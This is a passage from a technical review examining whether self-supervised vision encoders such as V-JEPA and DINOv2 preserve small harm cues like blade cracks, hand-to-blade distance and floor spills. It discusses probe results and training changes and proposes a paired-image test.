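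The review also describes a way to find cracks without labels. A generative network learns to restore only undamaged surfaces, so its output lacks the crack, and the difference between the photograph and the output shows where the crack is. A JEPA could in principle do the same. If the crack were masked, its predictor would output the embedding of undamaged metal, and the mismatch with the target embedding would reveal the crack. This works only if the target encoder gives cracked and undamaged patches noticeably different embeddings.

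## Do these encoders register a hand near a blade or liquid on the floor?

Masked latent prediction should reward an encoder for representing hands because a hand, unlike a hairline crack, helps predict a great deal about the rest of a video. A cup on a table usually moves because a hand moves it, so a visible arm helps a model predict what happens to a masked cup. Hands also move smoothly, so the model can infer part of a hidden path from the visible parts.

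However, the danger comes from the distance between the hand and the blade, which may be only a centimetre, not from the hand alone. An encoder could capture the hand without capturing that distance accurately. It could also capture both without separating dangerous scenes from safe ones.

### Why training does little for the last centimetre

Suppose a hand is reaching for a cup at 20 centimetres a second. If it is two centimetres away instead of one, the cup moves 0.05 seconds later. V-JEPA's training clips have about five frames a second, so this delay is about a quarter of the time between frames. Encoding that the hand is close to the cup improves the model's prediction a lot, but encoding the distance to the nearest centimetre hardly changes it.

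A hand's exact distance from a fixed blade is even less useful for prediction, because a bench saw, unlike a cup, doesn't move when a hand pushes it. An injury would change the scene, but injuries are rare in training video.

The gap between hand and blade is also hard to resolve. If a view one metre wide is scaled down to 224 pixels, a one-centimetre gap is about two pixels wide, and a single patch covers seven centimetres. At five frames a second, a hand moving at half a metre a second travels 10 centimetres between frames, so it can reach the blade from a safe distance without any frame showing it close by. A model trained to predict pixels would have the same problems with resolution and frame rate.

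### Where the hand is

There is good evidence that V-JEPA 2.1 encodes hands. *V-JEPA Hand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to recover the 3D joint positions of both hands from first-person video. Its main results come from an encoder retrained for the task, so they don't show what masked training alone captures. But the paper also tests a frozen encoder on ARCTIC, in which objects often hide the hands, and HOT3D, in which fast movement blurs them.

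The table gives the average joint error in millimetres. The last two encoders are DINOv3, trained on images, and VideoMAE, trained to reconstruct video pixels.

| Encoder | ARCTIC | HOT3D |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, trained for the task | 24.7 | 29.0 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, frozen | 17.3 | 15.2 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, retrained for the task | 15.8 | 13.6 |
| DINOv3, retrained for the task | 18.7 | 17.9 |
| VideoMAE, retrained for the task | 20.3 | 16.9 |

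The frozen V-JEPA 2.1 outperformed retrained versions of the other two pretrained encoders. The encoders had different pretraining data and input settings, so the prediction target may not explain the whole difference. The network that takes the embeddings as input is also much larger than an ordinary probe, with about half of the full model's 607 million parameters. Still, the same network did much worse with an encoder trained from scratch, so V-JEPA 2.1's embeddings must contain a lot of information about hands.

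Wei, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Human-JEPA*, found a similar strength for the whole body. They trained probes on frozen encoders to locate joints in photographs, including the wrists but not the fingers. V-JEPA 2.1 had an average precision of 0.614, compared with 0.564 for DINOv3 and 0.591 for Sapiens2, a larger model trained on pictures of people.

V-JEPA 2.1 was slightly weaker at outlines. When probes labeled clothing and body parts pixel by pixel, it scored 0.748, compared with 0.766 for DINOv3 and 0.767 for Sapiens2. Further training on videos of people raised its score for locating joints to 0.620 but lowered its outline score to 0.739. For a hand near a blade, the outline matters more than the joints because the distance to the blade is measured from the skin.

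### What the hand will do next

Mur-Labadia and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2.1 on two tasks that require anticipating what a person will do. They froze the encoder and trained the readouts on labelled examples.

The first task uses Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video. The readout receives embeddings of half a second of video and of a sharper image of its last frame. It must draw a box around the object the person will touch next, name the object and the action, and estimate the time until contact.

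V-JEPA 2.1 scored 7.71 out of 100 in mean average precision, which is higher when a model ranks its correct predictions above its wrong ones. A prediction is correct only if both names are right, the time is off by at most 0.25 seconds, and the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is more than half of their combined area. Because people often have several plausible next moves, the metric excludes up to four wrong predictions per example.

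The table shows how the score falls as the requirements increase. All rows except the last pool the examples instead of averaging over categories.

| What must be correct | V-JEPA 2, 1 billion parameters | V-JEPA 2.1, 2 billion | DINOv3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 45.7 | 50.7 | 50.2 |
| Box and object name | 34.4 | 39.3 | 40.9 |
| Box and action | 22.2 | 25.8 | 23.8 |
| Box and time to contact | 16.7 | 20.2 | 14.2 |
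| Everything | 6.26 | 8.20 | 5.82 |
| Everything, averaged over categories | 6.02 | 7.71 | 5.68 |

The overall score is low partly because it requires four correct answers at once, and partly because no model could anticipate every choice a person makes. The V-JEPA models stand out on timing, where even V-JEPA 2 beats the much larger DINOv3 despite drawing less accurate boxes. This suggests that training on video helps an encoder represent a hand's approach to an object. We can't credit latent prediction specifically, because the comparison doesn't include a video encoder trained on pixels.

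Even a perfect score would not show that an encoder can measure a one-centimetre gap, because a hand moving at 20 centimetres a second covers five centimetres in the 0.25 seconds that the test allows. The labels also describe the object the person goes on to use, so if someone reaches past a blade to pick up a pencil, the correct answer is the pencil, however close the hand came to the blade.

The second task uses EPIC-KITCHENS-100, which contains 100 hours of cooking filmed in 45 kitchens. The model receives four seconds of video that end one second before an action starts, and the readout gives five predictions from 3,568 possible actions, each a combination of a verb and a noun. Averaged across types of action, the right answer is among V-JEPA 2.1's five predictions 40.8% of the time, a measure called recall at 5. The best model in the comparison from outside the V-JEPA family, PlausiVL,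 has eight billion parameters and scored 27.6%. V-JEPA 2.1's score reflects its predictor as well as its encoder, because the readout uses both.

Naming the next action doesn't require measuring the gap between hand and blade either. If a cook is about to cut an onion, "cut onion" is the right answer whether the fingertips are one centimetre from the knife or five. The test seems to depend little on local detail in general. Among one-billion-parameter models, V-JEPA 2.1 scored 38.4 on it, slightly below V-JEPA 2's 39.7, although V-JEPA 2.1 did almost twice as well at labelling every pixel in a photograph.

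### Contact and distance

Tests of contact come closer to measuring the gap. In *Touch-JEPA*, Kweon, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained readouts to tell from video which parts of a hand are touching something, using pressure pads and sensor gloves to get the correct answers. A separate model tracked the hand, so the readouts didn't have to find it. The Touch-JEPA model adds components and further training to the smallest V-JEPA 2.1 encoder, but the researchers also tested V-JEPA 2.1 frozen.

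Averaged over three datasets, frozen V-JEPA 2.1 reached an AUROC of 0.832. The same type of readout reached 0.811 from the hand's shape and movement alone, so the images added little by this measure. Some parts of the hand touch things far more often than others, which makes a high AUROC easier to achieve. On one dataset, a fixed guess for each part of the hand scored 0.832 without using the video.

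A separate timing score removes this advantage by comparing different moments for the same part of the hand in the same clip. V-JEPA 2.1 scored 0.664, which means the readout ranked a moment with contact above one without about two times in three. Chance is 0.5, and the hand's shape and movement alone scored 0.611.

Touch-JEPA's further training, in which the model predicts masked embeddings at points on the hand's surface, raised the AUROC to 0.892 but the timing score only to 0.674. Its failures include brief touches by a single fingertip. Kweon and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations and don't estimate how common such failures are.

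These results don't show that the encoder would miss a one-centimetre gap. A fingertip resting on a surface looks almost the same as one held a millimetre above it, so detecting contact requires a finer distinction than detecting a hand close to a blade. A larger V-JEPA 2.1 encoder might also do better.

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* reports more encouraging results on clips of people pretending to do something. With all encoders frozen, the V-JEPA models recognised pretended actions better than the pixel-trained VideoMAE-v2. Their lead was larger on 13 types of action that the researchers judged to depend on fine contact cues, such as pretending to pick something up. But the researchers grouped the actions by verb and didn't check which cues the probe used. They also suggest that people may exaggerate their movements when pretending, which would let a probe recognise the actions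 without detecting contact.

The same study tested whether frozen embeddings distinguish opposite actions on the same object, such as taking a plate and putting it down. A linear probe was right 63.1% of the time with V-JEPA 2.1, 66.0% with V-JEPA 2 and 56.8% with VideoMAE-v2, where chance is 50%. A safety monitor would similarly need to distinguish a hand approaching a blade from one moving away. These scores are too low for that, although a probe that didn't average over the whole clip might do better.

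No one seems to have published a probe for the distance between a hand and a blade, and such a probe would have to be very precise. Suppose a probe locates the hand and the blade with an average error of 10 millimetres each. If these errors are independent and equally large in every direction, the estimated distance between the hand and the blade would typically be off by about 9 millimetres, which is almost as large as the gap we want to measure.

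Errors on real video can be larger than that. In the hand-tracking experiment by Li and colleagues, the frozen encoder misplaced the wrist relative to the camera by about 27 millimetres on ARCTIC and 24 on HOT3D. Much of this may be error in depth, which is hard to judge with a single camera. If the estimates put the hand and the blade too far away by the same amount, the gap between them is still correct. A probe trained to predict the gap directly could therefore be more accurate than these figures suggest.

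A robot can also lose precision after the encoder has processed the image. Kweon and colleagues describe a simulated robot carrying an object. With frozen V-JEPA 2.1, the move that the planner's model rated best was 2.5 centimetres from the correct one, compared with 1.0 centimetre for Touch-JEPA. In both cases, the researchers had averaged the patch embeddings in groups of 16, so each average covered a sixth of the image's width. This is only one example, but averaging on that scale could easily blur a narrow gap.

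### Does anything in the embedding mark danger?

Even an encoder that captured the gap between a hand and a blade perfectly might not represent it as dangerous, because pretraining without labels never requires the encoder to tell dangerous scenes from safe ones. Two scenes may have similar embeddings because they look alike or develop in similar ways, even if only one is dangerous.

Distance alone doesn't show whether a hand is in danger. A cook can safely guide a knife with the knuckles almost touching it, while a hand 10 centimetres from a running saw may be at serious risk. The risk also depends on whether the saw has a guard, which way the hand is moving and whether the person is paying attention. A camera can record some of this, but it can't show whether a stationary saw is about to start.

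A classifier trained on labelled hazards could learn to combine these features if the embedding contains them, but none of the tests above provides such labels. Ego4D treats contact with a knife as an ordinary interaction, and Touch-JEPA's sensors record that a finger is touching something, whether the handle or the edge. There seems to be no published test of a frozen V-JEPA encoder on workplace or kitchen hazards.

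### Liquid on the floor

Masked prediction has far fewer cues for a spill than for a hand. A mask can hide a small puddle completely, as it could the oil stain, and the puddle affects later events mainly when someone slips on it or reacts to it.

Clear water can also be difficult to see. Its surface reflects about 2% of the light that reaches it when viewed from directly above, but about 35% when viewed from 10 degrees above the floor, so the same puddle may be almost invisible to a ceiling camera and obvious to one on a low robot. Even a 2% reflection of a bright lamp can be brighter than a dark floor, so a puddle sometimes appears as an isolated highlight that shifts when the camera moves.

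Size is less of a problem for a puddle than for a crack. In a view one metre wide, shrunk to 224 pixels across, a 30-centimetre puddle spans 67 pixels, or about four patches. But in a view of a room five metres wide, it spans only 13 pixels, less than one patch.

Training on video from a moving camera, such as one worn on the head or mounted on a mobile robot, may preserve more information about spills than training on video from a fixed camera. V-JEPA masks the same region of the image in every frame, but this region covers the same area of floor only if the camera stays still. If the camera moves, a puddle hidden at the start of the clip may be visible by the end, and encoding it then helps the model predict what was hidden earlier. The puddle's highlights will have shifted, so encoding that the floor is wet may help more than encoding the puddle's exact brightness. No experiment seems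 to have tested whether camera movement has this effect.

There also seems to be no published test of a frozen I-JEPA or V-JEPA encoder on spills, puddles or wet floors. The closest test of V-JEPA is probably in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, which includes pretending to pour among 13 types of action that depend on fine cues. The missing stream of liquid helps distinguish it from real pouring. But a puddle in the background doesn't move or connect two containers, as a stream in the middle of the picture does.

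The evidence for DINOv2 is somewhat better. MVTec AD, one of the industrial inspection datasets from the previous section, includes oil on tiles and liquid on wood. Dinomaly scored nearly perfectly on it with a frozen DINOv2 encoder, so it is unlikely to have missed most of these stains. However, the photographs are close-ups under controlled lighting, and the detector had learned what the clean surfaces look like. As with other defects, DINOv2's view-matching loss may also be responsible for the result.

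Research on water and transparent objects mostly tests complete systems trained for the task. *Leveraging Self-Supervised Features for Efficient Flooded Region Identification in UAV Aerial Images* (2025) describes a network that finds floodwater in drone photographs by combining features from DINOv2 with those from DeepLabV3, a segmentation network, so the network's accuracy doesn't show how much DINOv2 contributes by itself. A flooded area seen from the air also looks very different from a puddle indoors. *Learning to Segment Liquids in Real-world Images* (2026) addresses liquids more directly, and *Glass Segmentation with Fusion of Learned and General Visual Features* (2026) covers the related problem of transparent surfaces. Success by a system trained to outline liquid or glass would show that the images contain enough information for the task, but not that masked latent prediction preserves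 that information.

The table compares the theory with the available evidence for each cue.

| Cue | What the theory predicts | What researchers have measured | What they don't seem to have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand near a blade | Training rewards encoding the hand, but does little to preserve the last centimetre of the gap | Hand position, contact, and the next object or action, using labelled readouts on frozen V-JEPA encoders | The distance between a hand and a blade, and whether a readout can tell dangerous scenes from safe ones |
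| Liquid on the floor | Training does little to preserve a small, still puddle unless the camera moves or people react to the puddle | Pretended pouring with frozen V-JEPA encoders, and stains in close-up with frozen DINOv2 | Spills, puddles or wet floors with a frozen I-JEPA or V-JEPA encoder |

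## How can a harm cue be kept, and how would one check that it was?

How to keep a cue depends on where it would otherwise be lost. If a crack vanishes when the camera image is shrunk, no change to the training loss can bring it back. A sharper image can preserve the crack, but this helps little if the encoder's response to cracks then fades during training.

### More pixels for the cue

Choosing an input size requires knowing roughly how small the cue is and how far it will be from the camera. Larger images take much more computation because a vision transformer compares every patch with every other. Its computation therefore grows with the square of the number of patches, as *Vision encoders should be image size agnostic and task driven* (2025) points out. Doubling the side of the image from 224 to 448 pixels raises the number of 16-pixel patches from 196 to 784, which means 16 times as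 many comparisons.

Halving the patch size to 8 pixels takes just as much compute. A crack one pixel wide then fills an eighth of each patch it runs straight across, instead of a sixteenth, but smaller patches can't restore detail that shrinking the image removed.

Enlarging one part of the picture at a time takes less computation. *PCLM* (2026), a method for finding small targets with a frozen CLIP encoder, halves the width of the scene that each patch covers, so about four times as many patches fall on the target. Covering the whole picture this way takes at least four crops. Four crops of 196 patches each need a quarter as many comparisons between patches as a single 448-pixel image, but the encoder can't relate what is in one crop to what is in another. This matters little if the sign of danger is a crack, but it matters a lot if a hand is in one crop and a blade is in the next.

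Raising the input resolution also does not change the training loss. I-JEPA's target blocks cover a fixed share of the image, so a block that could hide a whole crack at 224 pixels can still hide it at 448.

### Adding the cue to the loss

An auxiliary loss trains the encoder on a second task alongside latent prediction. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, prove what this can guarantee in a simple case. Their model has an encoder $E$, a predictor $T$ that receives the action $a$, and a small extra network $P$ that must output some chosen quantity $p(o)$ for each observation $o$. The world is deterministic, so an action always turns $o$ into the same next observation $f(o,a)$. If training brings both losses to zero, then for every observation and action

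$$T(E(o),a) = E(f(o,a)), \qquad P(E(o)) = p(o)$$

Two observations that differ in $p$, now or after the same series of actions, must have different embeddings. If they had the same embedding, the extra network would give the same output for both, so they would have the same value of $p$. The predictor would also give the same output for both after any given action, so the next two observations would share an embedding and therefore a value of $p$, and the same would hold at each later step.

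So one may not have to label the cue itself. Let $p$ be 1 if the blade is broken and 0 otherwise. If a cracked blade always breaks after ten cuts and a sound one never does, the encoder has to distinguish them from the start, even though nobody labelled the cracks. In practice, cracks predict breaks less reliably, losses don't reach zero, and two embeddings can differ by too little to tell apart. The training data would also have to include the breaks.

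Yu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with pictures of zero to eight objects. Each action adds or removes one object, and $p$ is 1 at only one count. Although $p$ has just two values, the embeddings formed nine clusters, one for each count, because the counts differ in how many steps they take to reach the one where $p$ is 1. A decoder could not recover the objects' shape, colour or position. When the researchers replaced $p$ with 256 random weighted sums of the pixels, the decoder recovered the positions and some of the colour and shape.

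So a well-chosen auxiliary task preserves the distinctions it depends on, but it won't necessarily preserve signs of a hazard that nobody thought of. The experiment may exaggerate how much else is lost, since Yu and colleagues made their plots when the clusters were tightest during training. The objects' positions also changed at random, so the pictures don't strictly meet the theorem's condition of a deterministic world.

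Other auxiliary tasks use information that a robot records anyway. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) adds a small network to LeWM that infers the robot's action from two embeddings. The paper's hypothesis is that LeWM otherwise drops small movable objects because they contribute little to the change between frames. The added task needs no cue labels, but it directly helps only with things the robot's actions affect. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) instead trains on the quantities that determine whether a task succeeds, and applies the loss to the predictor's output as well as the encoder's. Applying it to both makes sense for a harm cue too, because a planner compares predicted embeddings.

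### What the extra task costs

An auxiliary loss can make the embedding worse for other purposes. *Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA* (Adhikari, 2026) compared 18 variants of V-JEPA training, 14 of them on a mixture of videos and photographs. Ten of those 14 lost more than five percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-100, which tests recognition of 100 kinds of object. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the variants. Diving-48 tests the ability to tell apart 48 types of dive.

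| Added objective | ImageNet-100 | Something-Something v2 | Diving-48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy, %) | 24.86 | 8.39 | 8.68 |
| Predict how the embedding changes over time | −2.06 | +5.02 | −1.73 |
| Separate appearance from motion within the embedding | +1.88 | −1.39 | −1.52 |
| Both of these | −10.14 | −0.76 | −2.28 |
| Both, with more weight on badly predicted patches | +5.92 | +3.21 | −0.30 |
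| Predict the change in each patch's average colour | −13.16 | −4.18 | −0.30 |

The effect of combining these changes is hard to predict from their separate effects. On its own, separating appearance from motion improved results on ImageNet-100, but combining it with predicting change made them much worse until Adhikari also changed the weighting. These are single runs of a small model whose accuracy was low throughout, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Each run took about seven hours on four A100 processors.

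The objective in the last row would do almost nothing to preserve a crack, although its pixel target might make it seem the most promising for small marks. A crack one pixel wide and 0.3 darker than the metal changes the average brightness of a 16-by-16-pixel patch it crosses by only about 0.02. If neither the saw nor the camera moves, the change from frame to frame is zero with or without a crack. Neither Adhikari's objectives nor the tests target a particular small cue.

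### A loss on position

A localisation loss requires no labels. Ellis, Mendel and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Ultrasound-Video Segmentation with Feature Prediction and 3D Localised Loss*, added one to V-JEPA while training it further on ultrasound videos of the heart. At each step, they draw 100 pairs of hidden patches from each clip. A small network receives the predictor's output for both patches in a pair and has to say how far apart they are in time, height and width. The loss is

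$$L = \lambda L_{\text{JEPA}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{loc}}$$

where $L_{\text{loc}}$ is the squared error in these distances. The best $\lambda$ was 0.25, which puts three-quarters of the weight on localisation.

They then froze the encoder and trained a decoder to outline parts of the heart. The Dice score measures how well two outlines overlap, from 0 to 1. In the version of the model that gained most, the localisation loss raised the score from 0.795 to 0.822 with all the labels and from 0.683 to 0.740 with a tenth of them. In the best version, the gains were only 0.006 and 0.017. Keeping more of the original V-JEPA weights fixed during the further training raised the score more, from 0.747 to 0.828 without the localisation loss.

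A loss that rewards embeddings that indicate a patch's position probably would not preserve a crack, because the position is the same with or without one. The predictor also receives the position as part of the mask token, so in principle it could satisfy the loss by passing that code on. The better outlines suggest that the encoder gained something more useful, but a heart chamber covers many patches, so the result may not extend to a small crack. Like the position loss, V-JEPA 2.1's loss on visible patches needs no list of cues, and it seems more relevant because it concerns what each patch contains.

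### A predictor that allows for several outcomes

Stochastic and variational predictors address the compromise I-JEPA makes when a hidden region could contain several things, and they require no knowledge of the cue. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) gives the example of an obstacle that a route can pass on either side, where the average of the two routes goes straight through it. Its predictor outputs several weighted alternatives instead, so a rare failure can remain in the prediction with a small weight, perhaps 0.01 for "cracked" when a piece of blade is hidden. The prediction can include that alternative only if the target encoder gives cracked and intact blades different embeddings.

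S-JEPA, the model in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, has a random $z$ for the content of the hidden regions. During training, one small network sets the distribution of $z$ from both the context and the target, and another sets it from the context alone. The loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert s_y - g(s_x,z)\rVert^2 + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

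where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two distributions differ. It acts as a price on information about the target that the predictor receives through $z$. After training, $z$ comes from the context alone.

In the two-feature example, adding a one-bit $z$ made the unpredictable feature much cheaper to encode, and S-JEPA's priced $z$ has a similar effect. If a feature follows a bell curve and the context leaves it with variance $v$, the lowest possible loss is

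$$\frac{\beta}{2} + \frac{\beta}{2}\ln\frac{2v}{\beta}$$

as long as $v$ is greater than $\beta/2$. (This is a standard result about compressing a bell-curve variable, not a formula from the paper.) With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is 0.12 for encoding the predictable feature $a$ and 0.20 for the unpredictable feature $b$, compared with 0.19 and 0.99 without $z$.

The penalty for $b$ doesn't shrink in this way if the predictor only reports its uncertainty. Suppose it outputs a mean and a variance, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual target. The lowest loss is then 0.59 for $a$ and 1.41 for $b$, so encoding $b$ still gives a higher loss than encoding $a$, even when the predictor reports its uncertainty accurately.

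*VJEPA* (Huang, 2026), which is distinct from V-JEPA, describes a variational JEPA whose predictor outputs a distribution, and reports that it filters out highly variable distractions in a small artificial system. Huang presents this filtering as an advantage, which it is for distractions, but it also means that a model can represent uncertainty and still leave unpredictable detail out of its embeddings.

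In trained networks, S-JEPA beat I-JEPA on Clevr, but on iNaturalist, a test of distinguishing species, the larger of its two encoders scored 44.3 against I-JEPA's 48.4. Species often differ in small details, so the gain in coarse geometry evidently doesn't extend to all fine distinctions. These are single runs, and the I-JEPA scores for that encoder size come from another paper.

Stochastic prediction therefore mainly makes the prediction reflect uncertainty. It can weaken the pressure to discard a crack, but it doesn't reward the encoder for responding to one. S-JEPA keeps the stop-gradient, so training never directly adjusts the target encoder to include cracks. High uncertainty also doesn't reliably show where the prediction is wrong. Within a single image, the correlation between S-JEPA's uncertainty about a patch and its error there averaged only 0.16. The extra parts add about 1% to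 the parameter count, but mapping the uncertainty takes 50 runs of the predictor per image.

### A paired-image test for one cue

No one seems to have tested whether masked latent prediction itself causes an encoder to lose information about a hairline crack. The design below is a proposal that combines parts other researchers have used.

A test can start with large photographs of undamaged blades and a copy of each that differs only by a drawn crack. The crack should be drawn before the photograph is shrunk, so that the test includes any detail lost to the lower resolution, and its width should vary from a quarter of a pixel to four pixels at the encoder's input size. Some of the undamaged photographs should have a harmless pencil line of the same width and darkness, or a probe could succeed by detecting any dark line. Both photographs in a pair must go into the same split, training or test.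 The drawn cracks should also be checked against a smaller set of real ones.

*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) used similar pairs to test a frozen SigLIP encoder. Each picture contained a 14-pixel target among 10 to 50 other shapes, and a probe had to name the target's colour and shape. It passed only if it was right about both pictures in a pair. With one summary embedding for the whole picture, probes passed at most 3.5% of the time, close to the 2.8% expected by chance. The patch embeddings did contain the target's colour and shape, since a probe that learned which patches to weight passed 93.5% of the time, and one that received only the target's patches passed 99.3%.

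For the crack test, the same scoring gives a chance level of 25%, and a probe that can't distinguish the two photographs always fails.

Varying a crack's width should show how wide it must be for the encoder to detect it. *ResVision* (2026) ran a similar test by inserting squares of different sizes into one scene. The 4-pixel squares changed the encoder's output by more than the normal variation within the scene, but the 3-pixel squares did not. That threshold applies to one encoder and one picture, so a test on cracks should use many backgrounds.

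To isolate the effect of the training objective, the encoders should have the same architecture, training data and resolution. One would predict the embeddings of hidden patches and another their pixels, with the same masks and number of training steps. A third could add V-JEPA 2.1's loss on visible patches, and an untrained network would show how much information about a crack survives without learning.

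In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison by training DINO with and without iBOT's masked loss at four network sizes. They measured how well a linear probe could recover each patch's colour, edges and texture. In the two smaller networks, the masked loss made little overall difference. In the two larger ones, it lowered all six measures at the last layer, although some improved slightly in earlier layers. A crack test should therefore include at least two network sizes, because results from a small encoder might not hold for a large one.

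The probes should read the individual embeddings of the patches where the crack lies, as well as the average over all patches. If a crack crosses 4 of 196 patches, averaging would shrink its effect to about 2% of what it is in each of those patches. A probe that learns how much weight to give each patch is also useful, because the encoder may have stored information about the crack in a neighbouring patch.

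Each readout needs a linear probe and a stronger one, such as a small neural network, at several layers. A classifier trained directly on the shrunken pixels gives an estimate of how much of the crack was left for the encoder to find. The predictor needs a separate test in which part of the crack is visible. If the mask hides the whole crack, the visible parts of the two photographs are identical, so a predictor such as I-JEPA's has to return the same output for both.

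The table shows how to interpret the results.

| Pattern of results | What happened to the crack |
|---|---|
| The raw-pixel classifier and all the probes fail, but all succeed on a close-up | Lost to resolution |
| The raw-pixel classifier succeeds, but every probe fails on one encoder at every layer and succeeds on another encoder | Effectively unencoded |
| Probes succeed on earlier layers, but even the stronger ones fail on the last | Encoded inside the network, but effectively unencoded in its final output |
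| On the last layer, the stronger probe succeeds and the linear one fails | Encoded but hard to read |
| Probes succeed on single patches and fail on the average | Encoded in the patches but hard to read after averaging |
| Probes succeed on the encoder's output and fail on the predictor's output for a partly hidden crack | Unpredicted, but encoded |
| Linear probes succeed on the averaged last layer and on the predictor's output | Not discarded in any of the four senses |

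The objective is the likely cause only if the latent predictor loses a crack that its pixel-trained counterpart keeps.

With five widths, four layers, three readouts and two probes, the test yields 120 results per encoder. Even if no embedding contained anything about cracks, about six of these would pass a 5% significance test by chance. One should therefore use a separate set of pairs to choose the best layer and probe before looking at the test pairs.

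### Why a failed linear probe does not prove absence

Suppose two components of an embedding, $u$ and $v$, are each 1 or −1. They have the same sign if the blade is cracked and opposite signs if it isn't, and all four combinations are equally common. No weighted sum of $u$ and $v$ is correlated with the crack, so a linear probe trained in the usual way does no better than guessing. A probe that can multiply $u$ by $v$ is always right.

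*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) turns this idea into a definition. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of probes one is willing to use. The usable information about a label $Y$ in an embedding $Z$ is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid Z)$$

where $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the uncertainty left by the best probe in the set, first without the embedding ($\varnothing$) and then with it. If half the blades are cracked, $u$ and $v$ together provide no usable information for linear probes and one full bit for probes that can multiply them. A failed probe thus shows only that this set of probes could not use the information. *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders* (2024) makes the same point about its own linear probes on images, adding that the result applies only to the layer and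 token tested.

Stronger probes bring a different risk, because they can memorise their training examples instead of reading a feature from the embedding. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this problem in a review of such methods for language models. One check is to train the same probe on shuffled labels. If it learns those almost as well, its success on the real labels is weak evidence that the embedding contains the feature. Another check, from *Conditional probing* (2021), measures what an embedding adds to a simpler source of information. Here that source could be the brightness of the patch, since a crack also darkens it slightly.

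The raw-pixel classifier isn't a strict upper limit either. An encoder can't add information about a crack that the image lacks, but it can make the information that is there easier to use, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains. With few training pairs, a probe on the embeddings might detect cracks that the classifier misses. The classifier's failure is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the crack was lost to resolution.

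### Why a successful probe does not prove use

A probe can be trained specifically to detect cracks from an embedding, but a planner or hazard classifier built on the same embedding has its own objective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that later computation may never access information that a probe can recover.

Many planners that use these models choose the actions whose predicted embedding is closest to the embedding of a goal image. This distance measures how much the scene differs from the goal, and nothing in it represents danger. If an embedding has 1,024 independent components, each with a variance of one, and a crack shifts one of them by four standard deviations, a linear probe could detect the crack about 98% of the time. But the crack would add only 16 to the squared distance between two embeddings, which is about 2,048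 for unrelated scenes, so it would rarely change the plan. If the goal image shows the same cracked blade, the crack may not affect the distance at all.

A hazard classifier can also ignore a readable crack. If most of the cracked saws in its training data are rusty, it can get most of its answers right by detecting rust, and then miss a crack in a clean blade.

Kim calls it a mistake to treat probe results as evidence about planning when evaluating world models, and recommends testing control directly. With the paired photographs, one can give the planner or classifier both versions of a scene and check whether its output changes. If it does, one can replace the embeddings of the cracked patches with those from the intact photograph and see whether the output changes back. Belinkov describes interventions of this kind as a way to test whether a model uses a feature that a probe has found.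 A planner would also need some penalty for cutting with a damaged blade, because otherwise even a perfect embedding would not lead it to stop.
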